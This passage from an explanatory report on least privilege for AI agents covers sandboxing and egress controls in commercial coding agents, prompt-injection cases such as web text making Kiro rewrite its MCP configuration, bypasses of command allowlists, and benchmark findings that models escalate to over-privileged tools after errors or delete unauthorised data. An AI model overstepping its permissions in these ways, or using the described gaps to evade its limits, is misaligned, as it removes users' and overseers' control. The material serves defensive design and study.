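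Computer scientists studied the general form of this problem long before agents existed. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a user or program could ever acquire a particular right to an object. They called this the safety problem and proved that it is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can give the correct answer for every system. Procedures do exist for some restricted cases. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system that same year in which the time needed to find the answer grows linearly with the system's size.

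The calculation for the laptop agent is one of the easy cases. The lists of possible entries and rules are fixed, and no rule removes anything, so the set can grow only a limited number of times before the calculation stops. In the general model of Harrison and colleagues, programs can keep creating new objects and new holders of rights. An agent that writes scripts and starts sub-agents is closer to that model, so a closure calculated from a fixed list only approximates what the agent could do.

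Leaving out removals can also cause errors. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that a proof in the 1976 paper wrongly assumed that systems in which each command makes a single change are monotonic, which roughly means that an analyst can ignore the loss of rights. An agent may likewise gain power by deleting something, such as a line in its settings file that forbids a command. The auditor has to express that as a gain: "whoever can edit the settings file can run any command".

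Rules against combinations of permissions had an early practical use in phone security. *On lightweight mobile phone application certification* (2009) proposed Kirin, a service that checks each Android app at installation by comparing the app's security configuration against templates for undesirable properties. For example, a rule might match any app that requests permission to detect phone calls, record sound and use the internet. Many apps have a good reason to request one of these permissions, but an app with all three could secretly record calls and send them over the internet.

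The templates are conservative, so a match shows only that an app could do harm. Kirin can rely on the app's configuration because Android enforces it. Nothing enforces the declarations of agent skills, so an auditor who applied Kirin's method to an agent would need to check the list of what the agent can reach instead of what its skills declare.

### Permissions spread over several agents

A company may run many agents that each have modest permissions but can influence one another by passing messages or sharing files. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find dangerous combinations of permissions across such a group. One risk it covers is an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve another agent's access to it.

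The method begins by arranging the company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top, departments below them and individual resources at the bottom. The distance between two resources depends on how far down the tree one must go to find the smallest unit that contains both:

distance = 1 ÷ 2^(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of that unit, with the whole company at depth 0. Two resources that share only the company are 1/2 apart. Two in different departments of the same division are 1/8 apart, and two in the same department but different teams are 1/32 apart. Parisel multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, using the higher of the two resources' factors, and calls the result the blast radius. For a sensitive finance resource and a sensitive engineering resource in the same division, the factor is 1.75, so the blast radius is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875.

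The next step draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, and the largest blast radius between anything the first can write and anything the second can read reaches a threshold the company sets. If two agents can message each other directly, Parisel assumes influence in both directions and compares everything both can do. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This counterpart of the closure is deliberately pessimistic, since influencing an agent does not guarantee control over it.

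A group of agents passes if it meets three conditions. The actions in each agent's effective autonomy must stay within a maximum blast radius, the company must have explicitly allowed every arrow, and no pair of agents may collude. Parisel counts three patterns as collusion, whether or not the agents intend it: an agent can approve access for another agent it influences, an agent influences whoever approves its own access, or a linked pair's combined reach includes areas that the company wants to keep separate.

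Parisel applies the method to an invented company with ten agents and 18 resources, setting the threshold for arrows at 0.21875 and the maximum blast radius at 0.5. The calculation produces four arrows. Two agents exceed the maximum, each with a blast radius of 0.875, and one of them has no link to any other agent. Two pairs of agents match a collusion pattern, although each of the four agents has a blast radius of only 0.21875. In one pair, the first agent writes the evidence that the second reads before deciding whether to release something to the first. Someone reviewing either agent alone would find nothing wrong with its permissions.

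The example shows that the method can separate these cases, but Parisel built the example for that purpose, and the paper reports no test on a real company's permissions. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. Three of the four arrows, including those for both collusion pairs, have a value of exactly 0.21875, so a threshold of 0.22 would remove all three and the method would report no collusion.

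The threshold also causes the method to miss influence between agents whose resources are close together. If one agent requested payments, another approved them and both had access only to resources in the same finance department, their blast radius could be at most 2 × 1/32, or 0.0625. The method would draw no arrow between them, even if the requester could influence the approver. An auditor should therefore check every link between a requester and an approver directly, however close their resources are. Another limitation, which Parisel acknowledges, is that the blast radius ignores the type of action, so reading a resource counts the same as deleting it.

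## Restricting commands, files and network access

On a real machine, a limit is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it, whereas the laptop calculation assumed that any limit the developer set would hold. Designers have five main mechanisms to choose from, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Many ordinary mistakes | Almost nothing | The model misjudges, or follows injected text instead |
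| Command allowlist | Unlisted commands | Upkeep, and a prompt for each unlisted command | A listed program does what an unlisted one would have done |
| Policy check on each call | Calls whose tool or arguments break a rule | Rules for every tool, or extra model calls | The check examines the request, not its effects |
| Operating-system sandbox | Writes and connections outside the boundary, whatever the command | Some developer tools stop working | Exceptions, and parts of the agent program that run outside it |
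| Separate account, container or virtual machine | Access by the whole agent program to the rest of the computer | Setup work, sometimes administrator rights | Everything placed inside the boundary remains exposed |

Most coding agents combine several of these layers. The upper ones catch accidents with little overhead, but a designer who expects prompt injection has to rely mainly on the lower ones.

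### Instructions and command lists

The easiest limit to add is a sentence in the standing instructions, such as "do not change anything in the billing folder". It usually works, but nothing stops the tool call if the model misjudges or follows injected text instead.

With a command allowlist, the agent program, rather than the model, decides whether to run a command without asking the user. It does so only if the command matches a pattern on the list. Kiro, a coding environment from AWS, used such a list before version 1.0. AWS's *Privacy and security* explains that the program treated each command as one string and checked only how it began, without analysing chains of commands or special characters.

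The main problem is that a command's text does not determine its effects, and better parsing would not solve it. If the list permits the Python interpreter but forbids the command that deletes files, the agent can still write a Python program that deletes them. Build tools have the same weakness because they run whatever steps a project file specifies, and a coding agent needs to edit the project. Programs used mostly for reading may also have options that start other programs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a setting that automatically runs only known-safe read operations. Git, the standard version-control tool, still needs approval under this setting when used with certain options.

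Text matching also misses commands. Claude Code lets users list commands that may run outside its sandbox, and Anthropic notes that an entry for Docker, a tool for running containers, does not match a script that calls Docker. That miss is harmless because the script stays in the sandbox. In a list of forbidden commands, the same miss would let the script run, the kind of gap fail-safe defaults guard against.

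### Checking each call

A policy check examines each call, including its arguments, before the tool runs. This follows Surapani and colleagues' advice to authorise each call separately. They connect this advice with complete mediation, the long-established principle that a system should check every access.

AWS's *Capability-based permissions* describes how Kiro 1.0 replaced its command lists with rules that apply to a type of action, such as reading files or fetching web pages, and either deny it, ask the user or allow it. In earlier versions, a user who wanted to keep the agent away from a file of secrets had to block it separately in every tool that could read files, and forgetting one left the file readable through that tool. When rules conflict, the most restrictive applies, whichever settings file it came from. Rules for shell commands still match only the start of the command's text,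 so a rule that allows everything beginning with the name of a build tool is as weak as before.

A second model can also decide whether to approve an action. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewer agent, which checks them for data theft, credential searches, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. The reviews use extra model calls and cover only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, so anything the agent does inside the sandbox runs without review.

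### Hiding tools until the task needs them

Iyer and Babu propose a method called risk-aware causal gating. At each step, before the model writes a call, the method recalculates which tools the model can see. The surrounding program must refuse calls to any other tool.

The designer first writes a contract for every tool. The contract states what must be true before the tool can run, what becomes true afterwards, and whether its risk is low, medium or high. A medium- or high-risk tool also needs an authorising fact, such as "the user has confirmed the recipient". The method then looks for the chain of tools from the present state to the goal with the lowest score:

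score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The designer chooses λ, which sets how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a risky tool. At λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps. The method shows the model only the next tools on the chosen chain, and hides a risky one until its authorising fact is present. If no trusted step can supply that fact, the method stops and requests help from the user.

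In one example, the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent searches the mail, reads the message, drafts a reply and sends it. The sending tool stays hidden until the recipient is confirmed, so text injected before then cannot trigger it.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 invented tasks with 100 simulated tools for mail, calendars and files. They wrote three injected instructions for each of 80 of these tasks, so each method faced 240 attacks. The agent in the main test was a simple program that obeyed an injected instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. The methods below differ in the information they use to choose which tools the agent can see.

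| Tools the agent can see | Information used | Risky tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | None | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | Wording of the request | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool that could run now | Preconditions | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next tools towards the goal | Preconditions and effects | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
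| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | Full contracts | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | Full contracts | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, presumably because the tools that matched the request were often the ones the attacker wanted. At λ = 0.5, the method repeatedly selected short, risky routes that its authorisation rule blocked, so some tasks failed.

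Seven commercial and open models gave the same result when they replaced the simple program. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time with the next-tools method and never with risk-aware gating, which used about 17% more tokens. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test software forced the models to pick a tool, so the identical figures probably reflect which tools were visible more than the models' judgement.

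The method's inventors built the benchmark that produced these results and wrote the contracts by hand. The defence also fails if an attacker can forge an authorising fact. In the benchmark, reading an email can supply the fact that authorises replying to the message or deleting it. Iyer and Babu specify that this fact must come from verified metadata or the user, never from the message text. A real mail tool would have to keep verified metadata separate from message text while loading an untrusted email.

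Contracts suit a tool that does one thing. "Send email" has an obvious effect and risk, but a shell command can have almost any effect, depending on its text and the files it runs. In a contract for the whole shell, the designer would have to rate it high-risk, and then either authorise it almost permanently or leave a coding agent unable to work. The effect of a mouse click also varies, depending on what is on the screen. When Claude Code controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop and asks for permission for each application, which is much coarser than a rule about individual actions.

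### Sandboxes in current coding agents

An operating-system sandbox limits the process that runs a command, and every process it starts inherits those limits. The limits apply however the command is worded. The Python program from the earlier example can still delete files inside the project, but it cannot delete anything outside the permitted folders.

Anthropic and OpenAI document the following arrangements for commands that their agents run on a user's own computer.

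| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes, in the default permissions mode |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | No native sandbox | Its own native sandbox |
| Where commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
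| Network | No destinations allowed until someone approves them | Off |

Seatbelt is part of macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the computer's files and network, and seccomp filters the process's requests to the kernel. Windows users can run either agent with the Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

Both default settings restrict writing far more than reading. If the developer in the laptop example only turned on Claude Code's sandbox, commands could still open her private keys, and only the network limit would stop them from sending the keys out. To block the reading as well as the sending, she would also need Anthropic's setting that stops commands from reading home directories and mounted drives outside the project.

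She would also need to check Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the user has set to run at certain moments), because the sandbox covers only shell commands. A sandbox rule against reading a file does not stop the file tool from reading it, and the list of allowed network destinations does not limit the web tool. Separate permission rules cover the file and web tools.

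Exceptions can weaken the boundary further. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to run it outside, and the user or a classifier decides, depending on the mode. If the user has already written a rule allowing that command, it runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. Someone who added the rule to avoid interruptions may not realise this. Administrators can switch off the retry and make the program refuse to start without a sandbox.

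People make exceptions to sandboxing because it breaks ordinary tools. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, for example, so users exempt it. Anthropic warns that a broad exemption covers everything the tool can do, and that the agent may be able to write the file the tool then runs.

### Separate accounts, containers and virtual machines

OpenAI's work on Windows shows why a designer may need a separate account. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users of Codex originally had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Windows had isolation features, but none suited a coding agent. AppContainer is for apps whose needs are known in advance. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable desktop, but Codex needed the user's real project and tools. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox. Integrity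 labels could have restricted where Codex wrote, but would have opened the project folder to every other low-trust process on the computer.

OpenAI's first version ran commands under the user's own account with a special token. Windows then allowed a write only if both the user and an invented "sandbox" identity had permission for that location. This worked well for files, but the network limit relied on settings that sent common tools to a dead address. Wiesen calls it "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and connect anyway, and some harmless programs would have done so by accident. Windows Firewall could enforce a block, but it could not target only the restricted commands while they ran under the user's account.

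The current version therefore creates two local accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. Setup requires administrator rights and extra work to let the new accounts read the files that the user can read. Windows normally closes each user's profile folder to other accounts, and OpenAI had to relax this because it wanted Codex to keep broad read access. A designer who wanted stricter limits could leave that folder closed.

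The entire agent program, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks, can run inside a container or virtual machine. Anthropic says that anyone who turns off Claude Code's permission prompts should always run the whole program in one of these or in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that uses the same technology as the command sandbox. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation because it has its own kernel. Willison notes that Anthropic runs Claude Cowork, another of its agents, in a full virtual machine.

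The boundary protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. Designers can also accidentally let an agent bypass the boundary by exposing the Docker control socket, which programs use to control Docker. Access to that socket amounts to access to the host computer.

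### Egress control

A control on outbound traffic fails if the program has another route to the network. Claude Code's sandbox blocks every route except a proxy, which makes connections on behalf of sandboxed commands. The proxy runs on the user's computer but outside the sandbox, so sandboxed commands cannot alter its rules.

Anthropic describes how a connection proceeds:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect it to a named host.
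2. The proxy compares the name with the allowed and denied lists. A denied host is always refused.
3. If the host is on neither list, the user or a classifier decides, depending on the mode. A strict setting refuses all such hosts automatically.
4. The proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the computer itself or to certain other local addresses, such as a cloud provider's metadata service.

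Claude Code directs commands to the proxy through settings much like those in OpenAI's first Windows version. A program that ignores these settings cannot connect at all from Claude Code's sandbox, whereas in OpenAI's version it could connect directly. Many database clients ignore them and therefore fail even when their destination is on the allowed list.

When Claude Code uses both its sandbox and its classifier, the model attaches a list of hosts to each command that needs them. Once the classifier approves the list, the hosts are open to that command alone and only while it runs. The mode that skips permission prompts, however, lets commands contact any host not explicitly denied, unless the strict setting is on. A user who chose that mode to save time would also lose most of the control over outbound connections.

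Codex, by contrast, starts with network access off. According to OpenAI, turning it on gives unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a proxy, which is off by default. An auditor who finds network access enabled should therefore check the proxy setting too. The cloud version of Codex can download the software a project needs during setup, but by default it goes offline before the agent starts.

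A list of allowed hosts does not control what the agent sends to them. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub accept uploads from anyone with an account, so an agent allowed to contact such a site may be able to send data to a stranger through it. Anthropic warns of this risk. It also warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its true destination, because the proxy normally relies on the hostname it receives and does not decrypt the traffic. A company can install its own proxy that decrypts and inspects connections, but it then has another sensitive service to run.

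Network limits also depend on file limits, because an agent that can write anywhere may be able to restore its network access by changing the system.

### Protecting the agent's own settings

An agent must not be able to write to the files that set its permissions or start its helper programs, because it could then remove its own limits. In 2026, according to The Hacker News, researchers found that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro rewrite its list of MCP servers and run an attacker's code. AWS fixed this by requiring approval before Kiro writes to such files.

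The fix applies in both of Kiro's working modes. AWS had responded to a similar report in 2025 by adding a prompt only in supervised mode, while the default mode kept writing the file without asking. Checks on configuration files need to cover the mode people use.

An agent can also run commands indirectly, by writing to files that other programs run automatically. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a related flaw, fixed in Kiro 0.11, that let the agent write too freely to files that could run commands when someone opened a folder. Claude Code's sandbox protects shell start-up files, editor settings, Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) and Claude Code's own settings. Permission rules cannot exempt these paths, so the only way to lift the protection is to turn off the sandbox's file limits altogether. Some Git operations fail because they need to replace a protected file.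 Codex likewise makes its own settings folder and Git's folder read-only for commands, even inside a project that those commands can otherwise change.

A project written by a stranger can also contain settings for the agent. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would switch off the sandbox's file limits. Kiro 1.0 stores its rules for each project in the user's home directory, outside the project. For company computers, AWS provides a policy file that only an administrator can change. The file can deny actions or require a prompt, but it cannot grant access.

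Running the whole agent program in a sandbox makes this rule harder to follow, because the program needs to write some of its own configuration. Anthropic tells users of its sandbox runtime to allow writes to Claude Code's configuration folder but deny writes to the sensitive paths within it. Without those denials, a session could add a hook or an MCP server that runs without any sandbox the next time the user starts the program normally. On Linux, the runtime builds its built-in list of protected paths only at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review everything the agent created during an unattended run.

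## Whether models choose the less powerful tool

A sandbox or policy check limits what an agent may do, but several tools within that limit can often do the same job. Suppose a manager asks a company's agent to record that an employee has a new supervisor. The agent could use the ordinary personnel form, which validates the change, notifies the people concerned and leaves an audit record, or it could write directly to the employee database, which skips those steps. The permission checks allow both, but only the form follows least privilege, because a mistake in a direct database write could damage any employee's record.

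Authorisation determines which tools an agent may use, and in most agent programs the model then chooses among them. An administrator could withdraw the database tool, but the agent could not then do the rarer jobs that need it. Iyer and Babu's gating method narrows the choice at each step, but someone must first write a contract for every tool.

### How ToolPrivBench tests the choice

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios that test whether agents choose the less powerful tool. Each scenario has one task and six simulated tools, three standard and three more powerful. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

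To find realistic settings, the researchers rated about 3,600 existing tools for risk and picked eight fields in which powerful tools are common, such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. They combined each field with five ways a tool can exceed what a task needs: higher authority, wider scope, longer-lasting changes, bypassed safeguards and excess data. A language model wrote the scenarios in neutral terms, without words such as "safe" and "dangerous". Two other models checked that each tool could complete the task by itself. Two people then reviewed every remaining scenario and discarded those in which a standard tool could not complete the task or the difference in privilege was unclear.

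The agent has five turns. The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools work the first time. A scenario counts against the agent if it uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

In one case, a small model called Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. It called the standard enrolment tool, which returned an error message with an instruction to retry. It then called an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, and told the user that the enrolment had succeeded.

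The rates for the eleven models in the main test, some of them worked out here from the study's breakdown by type of risk, were:

| Model | Scenarios with premature use of a powerful tool |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
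| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% |

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa later wrote that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. These figures match the study, but the agents' standard tools had been set to fail at first. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool prematurely in 53 scenarios, but it chose that tool first in only 5 of them. It had already tried one standard tool in 13 and two in 35. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how a model reacts to an error.

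### Training for restraint

Ordinary safety training does not reliably teach models to choose less powerful tools for harmless tasks, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training with AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its premature use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its premature use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

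The researchers then trained three small Qwen models for least privilege. The models first imitated 1,994 worked examples of comparing the tools' permissions and keeping to standard tools after an error. They then practised on other tasks, with a base reward of 1 for finishing with standard tools alone, 0.3 for trying every standard tool before escalating to a powerful one, and −1 for using a powerful tool too early.

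After this training, Qwen3-8B used powerful tools prematurely in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. All three kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool selection. Those tests measure general ability, so they are weak evidence of whether a model that avoids powerful tools still finishes its work. The training tasks also used the benchmark's failure pattern, with an error on the first call and success on the second, so the models may partly have learned that pattern.

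An independent follow-up gives reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained another small model on 1,500 tasks with working terminal commands and MCP tools. They scored each action on six kinds of power, including writing, contact with outside systems and access to secrets, and penalised only power beyond what the task allowed. For example, if the task was to read a bug report and suggest a repair, any write counted as excess.

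On 500 of Tu and Tu's own held-out tasks, training raised the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority from 64.4% to 98.5%. On ToolPrivBench, the same model's rate of premature use barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. It fell to 38.1% only after 400 more training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. After that extra training, task success rose from 514 to 533 of the 544 scenarios. Tu and Tu conclude that training can supplement permission gates and sandboxes but cannot replace them.

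### Instructions and written limits

A designer can also tell the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level before escalating. Yang and colleagues found that such an instruction helped, but less as failures accumulated.

Written limits on a particular job have had mixed results. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a document stating what a skill could and could not do, then asked them to choose tools for a request. The models chose tools beyond those needed in 44% to 61% of cases. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, every model failed at least 75% of the time, though failures also include empty or unreadable answers. The measure is strict because it counts any tool outside the reference set as excess, even one no more powerful than the tools in the set.

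Stating a limit in the request itself worked better in a study of coding agents. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder and recorded actions that nobody had authorised, such as deleting the only backup of some passwords. Claude Code took such actions in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt did not say what it was authorised to do, and in none of the same scenarios when the prompt did. Users can therefore prevent many mistakes by stating limits, but they have to foresee which limits will matter.

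### Labelling tools with their privilege

A model can follow an instruction to choose the least powerful tool only if it can tell which tool that is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels help in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* In this October 2026 experiment, eight models attempted all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios under five conditions:

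- no added information
- a least-privilege instruction
- a label on each tool giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10
- the instruction and the labels together
- a label of similar format giving the tool's typical response time, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect

Although nothing enforced the privilege labels, they reduced premature use of powerful tools on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at only 1.5%. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1% with labels, to 9.9% with the instruction and to 2.9% with both. The response-time labels did not significantly reduce the rate on any model and raised it on two, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

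Much of the improvement from labels alone came from agents delaying their use of powerful tools rather than avoiding it. The benchmark stops counting the use of a powerful tool as premature once the agent has tried all three standard tools, even though each would work on a second call. In one scenario about publishing an article, Qwen3.5-397B without labels tried one standard tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried each standard tool once and then used the same powerful tool, which the benchmark no longer counted as premature. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool and succeeded.

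A stricter measure is how often the agent finished the task without using a powerful tool. The last column below shows how often it used one at any point, including after it had tried every standard tool.

| Model | Finished safely, no added information | Labels | Instruction | Both | Used a powerful tool, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.8% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 31.2% | 67.5% |
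| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Claude's low figures mostly reflect caution. It typically tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which the benchmark counts as an unfinished task. The instruction raised its completion rate by 12 points, apparently by prompting it to retry. With labels, Llama's overall completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, largely because it called tools that did not exist. For most other models, neither labels nor the instruction changed completion by more than about seven points, and DeepSeek completed more tasks with either.

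To isolate the effect of tool failures, Parkinson and colleagues also ran the three smallest models with every tool working from the start. Without labels or the instruction, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios. When the standard tools failed at first, its rate of premature use was 56.6%.

Labels would probably work less well in practice, because the experiment's cost labels separated standard tools from powerful ones perfectly in every scenario. In a test on two small models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the labels were random, but this also suggests that a model will follow a wrong label. Labels therefore have to come from a source that neither an MCP server's supplier nor an attacker can alter.

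A single number may also fail to rank the options. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had no unique least-privileged choice, because several minimal sets of permissions would do and each allowed different operations. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and one that reaches 355.

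### Making privilege a cost in planning

The labels in that experiment were fixed, but the risk of granting another permission depends on which ones the agent already has. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues propose calculating that risk as the agent works and showing it to the model before it chooses a tool.

Under the proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of authority and can temporarily gain more within limits set by its owner. A ceiling forbids certain combinations altogether, such as having all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. An issuer outside the model grants each extra permission for a limited time and deducts from a slowly refilling budget for every minute the agent holds it. The model can return a permission early to conserve its budget. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

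The charge per minute is:

cost rate = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, set at 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for a permission requested soon after others, so permissions requested in a burst count for more. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer always refuses a permission that would give the session the third property.

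In the paper's example, an agent must repair a failing build after reading public issues, which exposed it to untrusted text. Reading the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to the public repository adds a second property, so holding both permissions costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then returns both permissions, it spends 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would cost 240 units.

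These figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and the proposal has not been tested with a working agent. It leaves open whether a model would respond to the costs or ignore them. The labelling experiment partly answers this, because fixed labels changed which tools models tried first, but it did not test costs that change, early return of permissions or an enforced budget.

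The budget and ceiling limit how much extra authority the agent can hold over time, regardless of how the model behaves, provided that every route to a resource passes through the issuer. The laptop agent in the earlier example would not meet that condition because it can read private keys directly from the home directory. A budget also cannot undo harm done in seconds, such as the publication of a secret, so the proposal reserves the ceiling or individual approval for irreversible actions.

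### How far a designer may rely on restraint

A designer may rely on a model's tendency to choose less powerful tools to make accidents less frequent, but not to limit what the agent can do. Even GPT-5.2 with both labels and the instruction used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 13 of 544 scenarios (2.4%). That rate may be acceptable if the tool sends too many reminders, but not if it can erase a customer database. ToolPrivBench also includes no attackers, so an auditor should still calculate effective authority for the worst case, in which prompt injection succeeds.

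A model's restraint also depends on the software around it. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent program. The lowest rates came from a program that asks before continuing. A designer should therefore test the model and program together, with tools that fail, and repeat the test after changing either.

Labels and a least-privilege instruction are easy to add, and worth including if that test shows that the agent still finishes its work. Because errors prompt most of the escalation, the agent program could also retry a failed call before passing the error to the model. Retrying is safer for reads than for payments, which a second attempt might duplicate. Labels help very little with a shell, because a shell has no single level of privilege.

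## Designing approval prompts and default settings

A designer who cannot rely on a model to avoid unwanted actions can make the agent program ask a person to allow or refuse an action before taking it. Such an approval prompt lets users apply their knowledge of what they meant, which no allowlist contains. If the laptop agent proposes to delete a branch (a separate line of work) from the company's code repository, the developer may be the only one who knows whether anyone still needs it.

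Users review only the actions that trigger a prompt, and they see only what the prompt displays. For example, a request to run a build script looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with the script. After enough prompts, users also stop reading them and approve out of habit, which is known as approval fatigue.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic gave no sample size, period or method for this figure. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%, also without a method.

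A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless. Anthropic contrasts that rate with the 39% of the agent's plans that users reject. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates are hard to compare.

An experiment in the later post measures attention more directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers' own files were not at risk, so people may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was announcing a replacement for the prompts.

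Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips approval prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

### When an agent makes ten harmful requests

Suppose an agent makes ten harmful requests and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 89%.

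| Chance of catching each request | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 89% | 69% |
| 99% | 10% |

These figures assume that missing one request doesn't change the reviewer's chance of missing the next. In practice, someone who misunderstands one kind of command will probably approve it every time. In the extreme case, a reviewer with an 80% catch rate catches either all ten requests or none, so the chance that anything passes is only 20%, but then all ten pass. Fatigue also lowers the catch rate as the session goes on.

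The calculation also assumes that the agent may keep trying after a refusal. If the program ended the session at the first refusal, harm would occur only if the first request passed, a 20% chance. If it stopped after three refusals in a row, the chance would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, provided the ten requests came one after another. Claude Code's automatic approval mode goes back to asking the user after three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present.

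### Automatic approval

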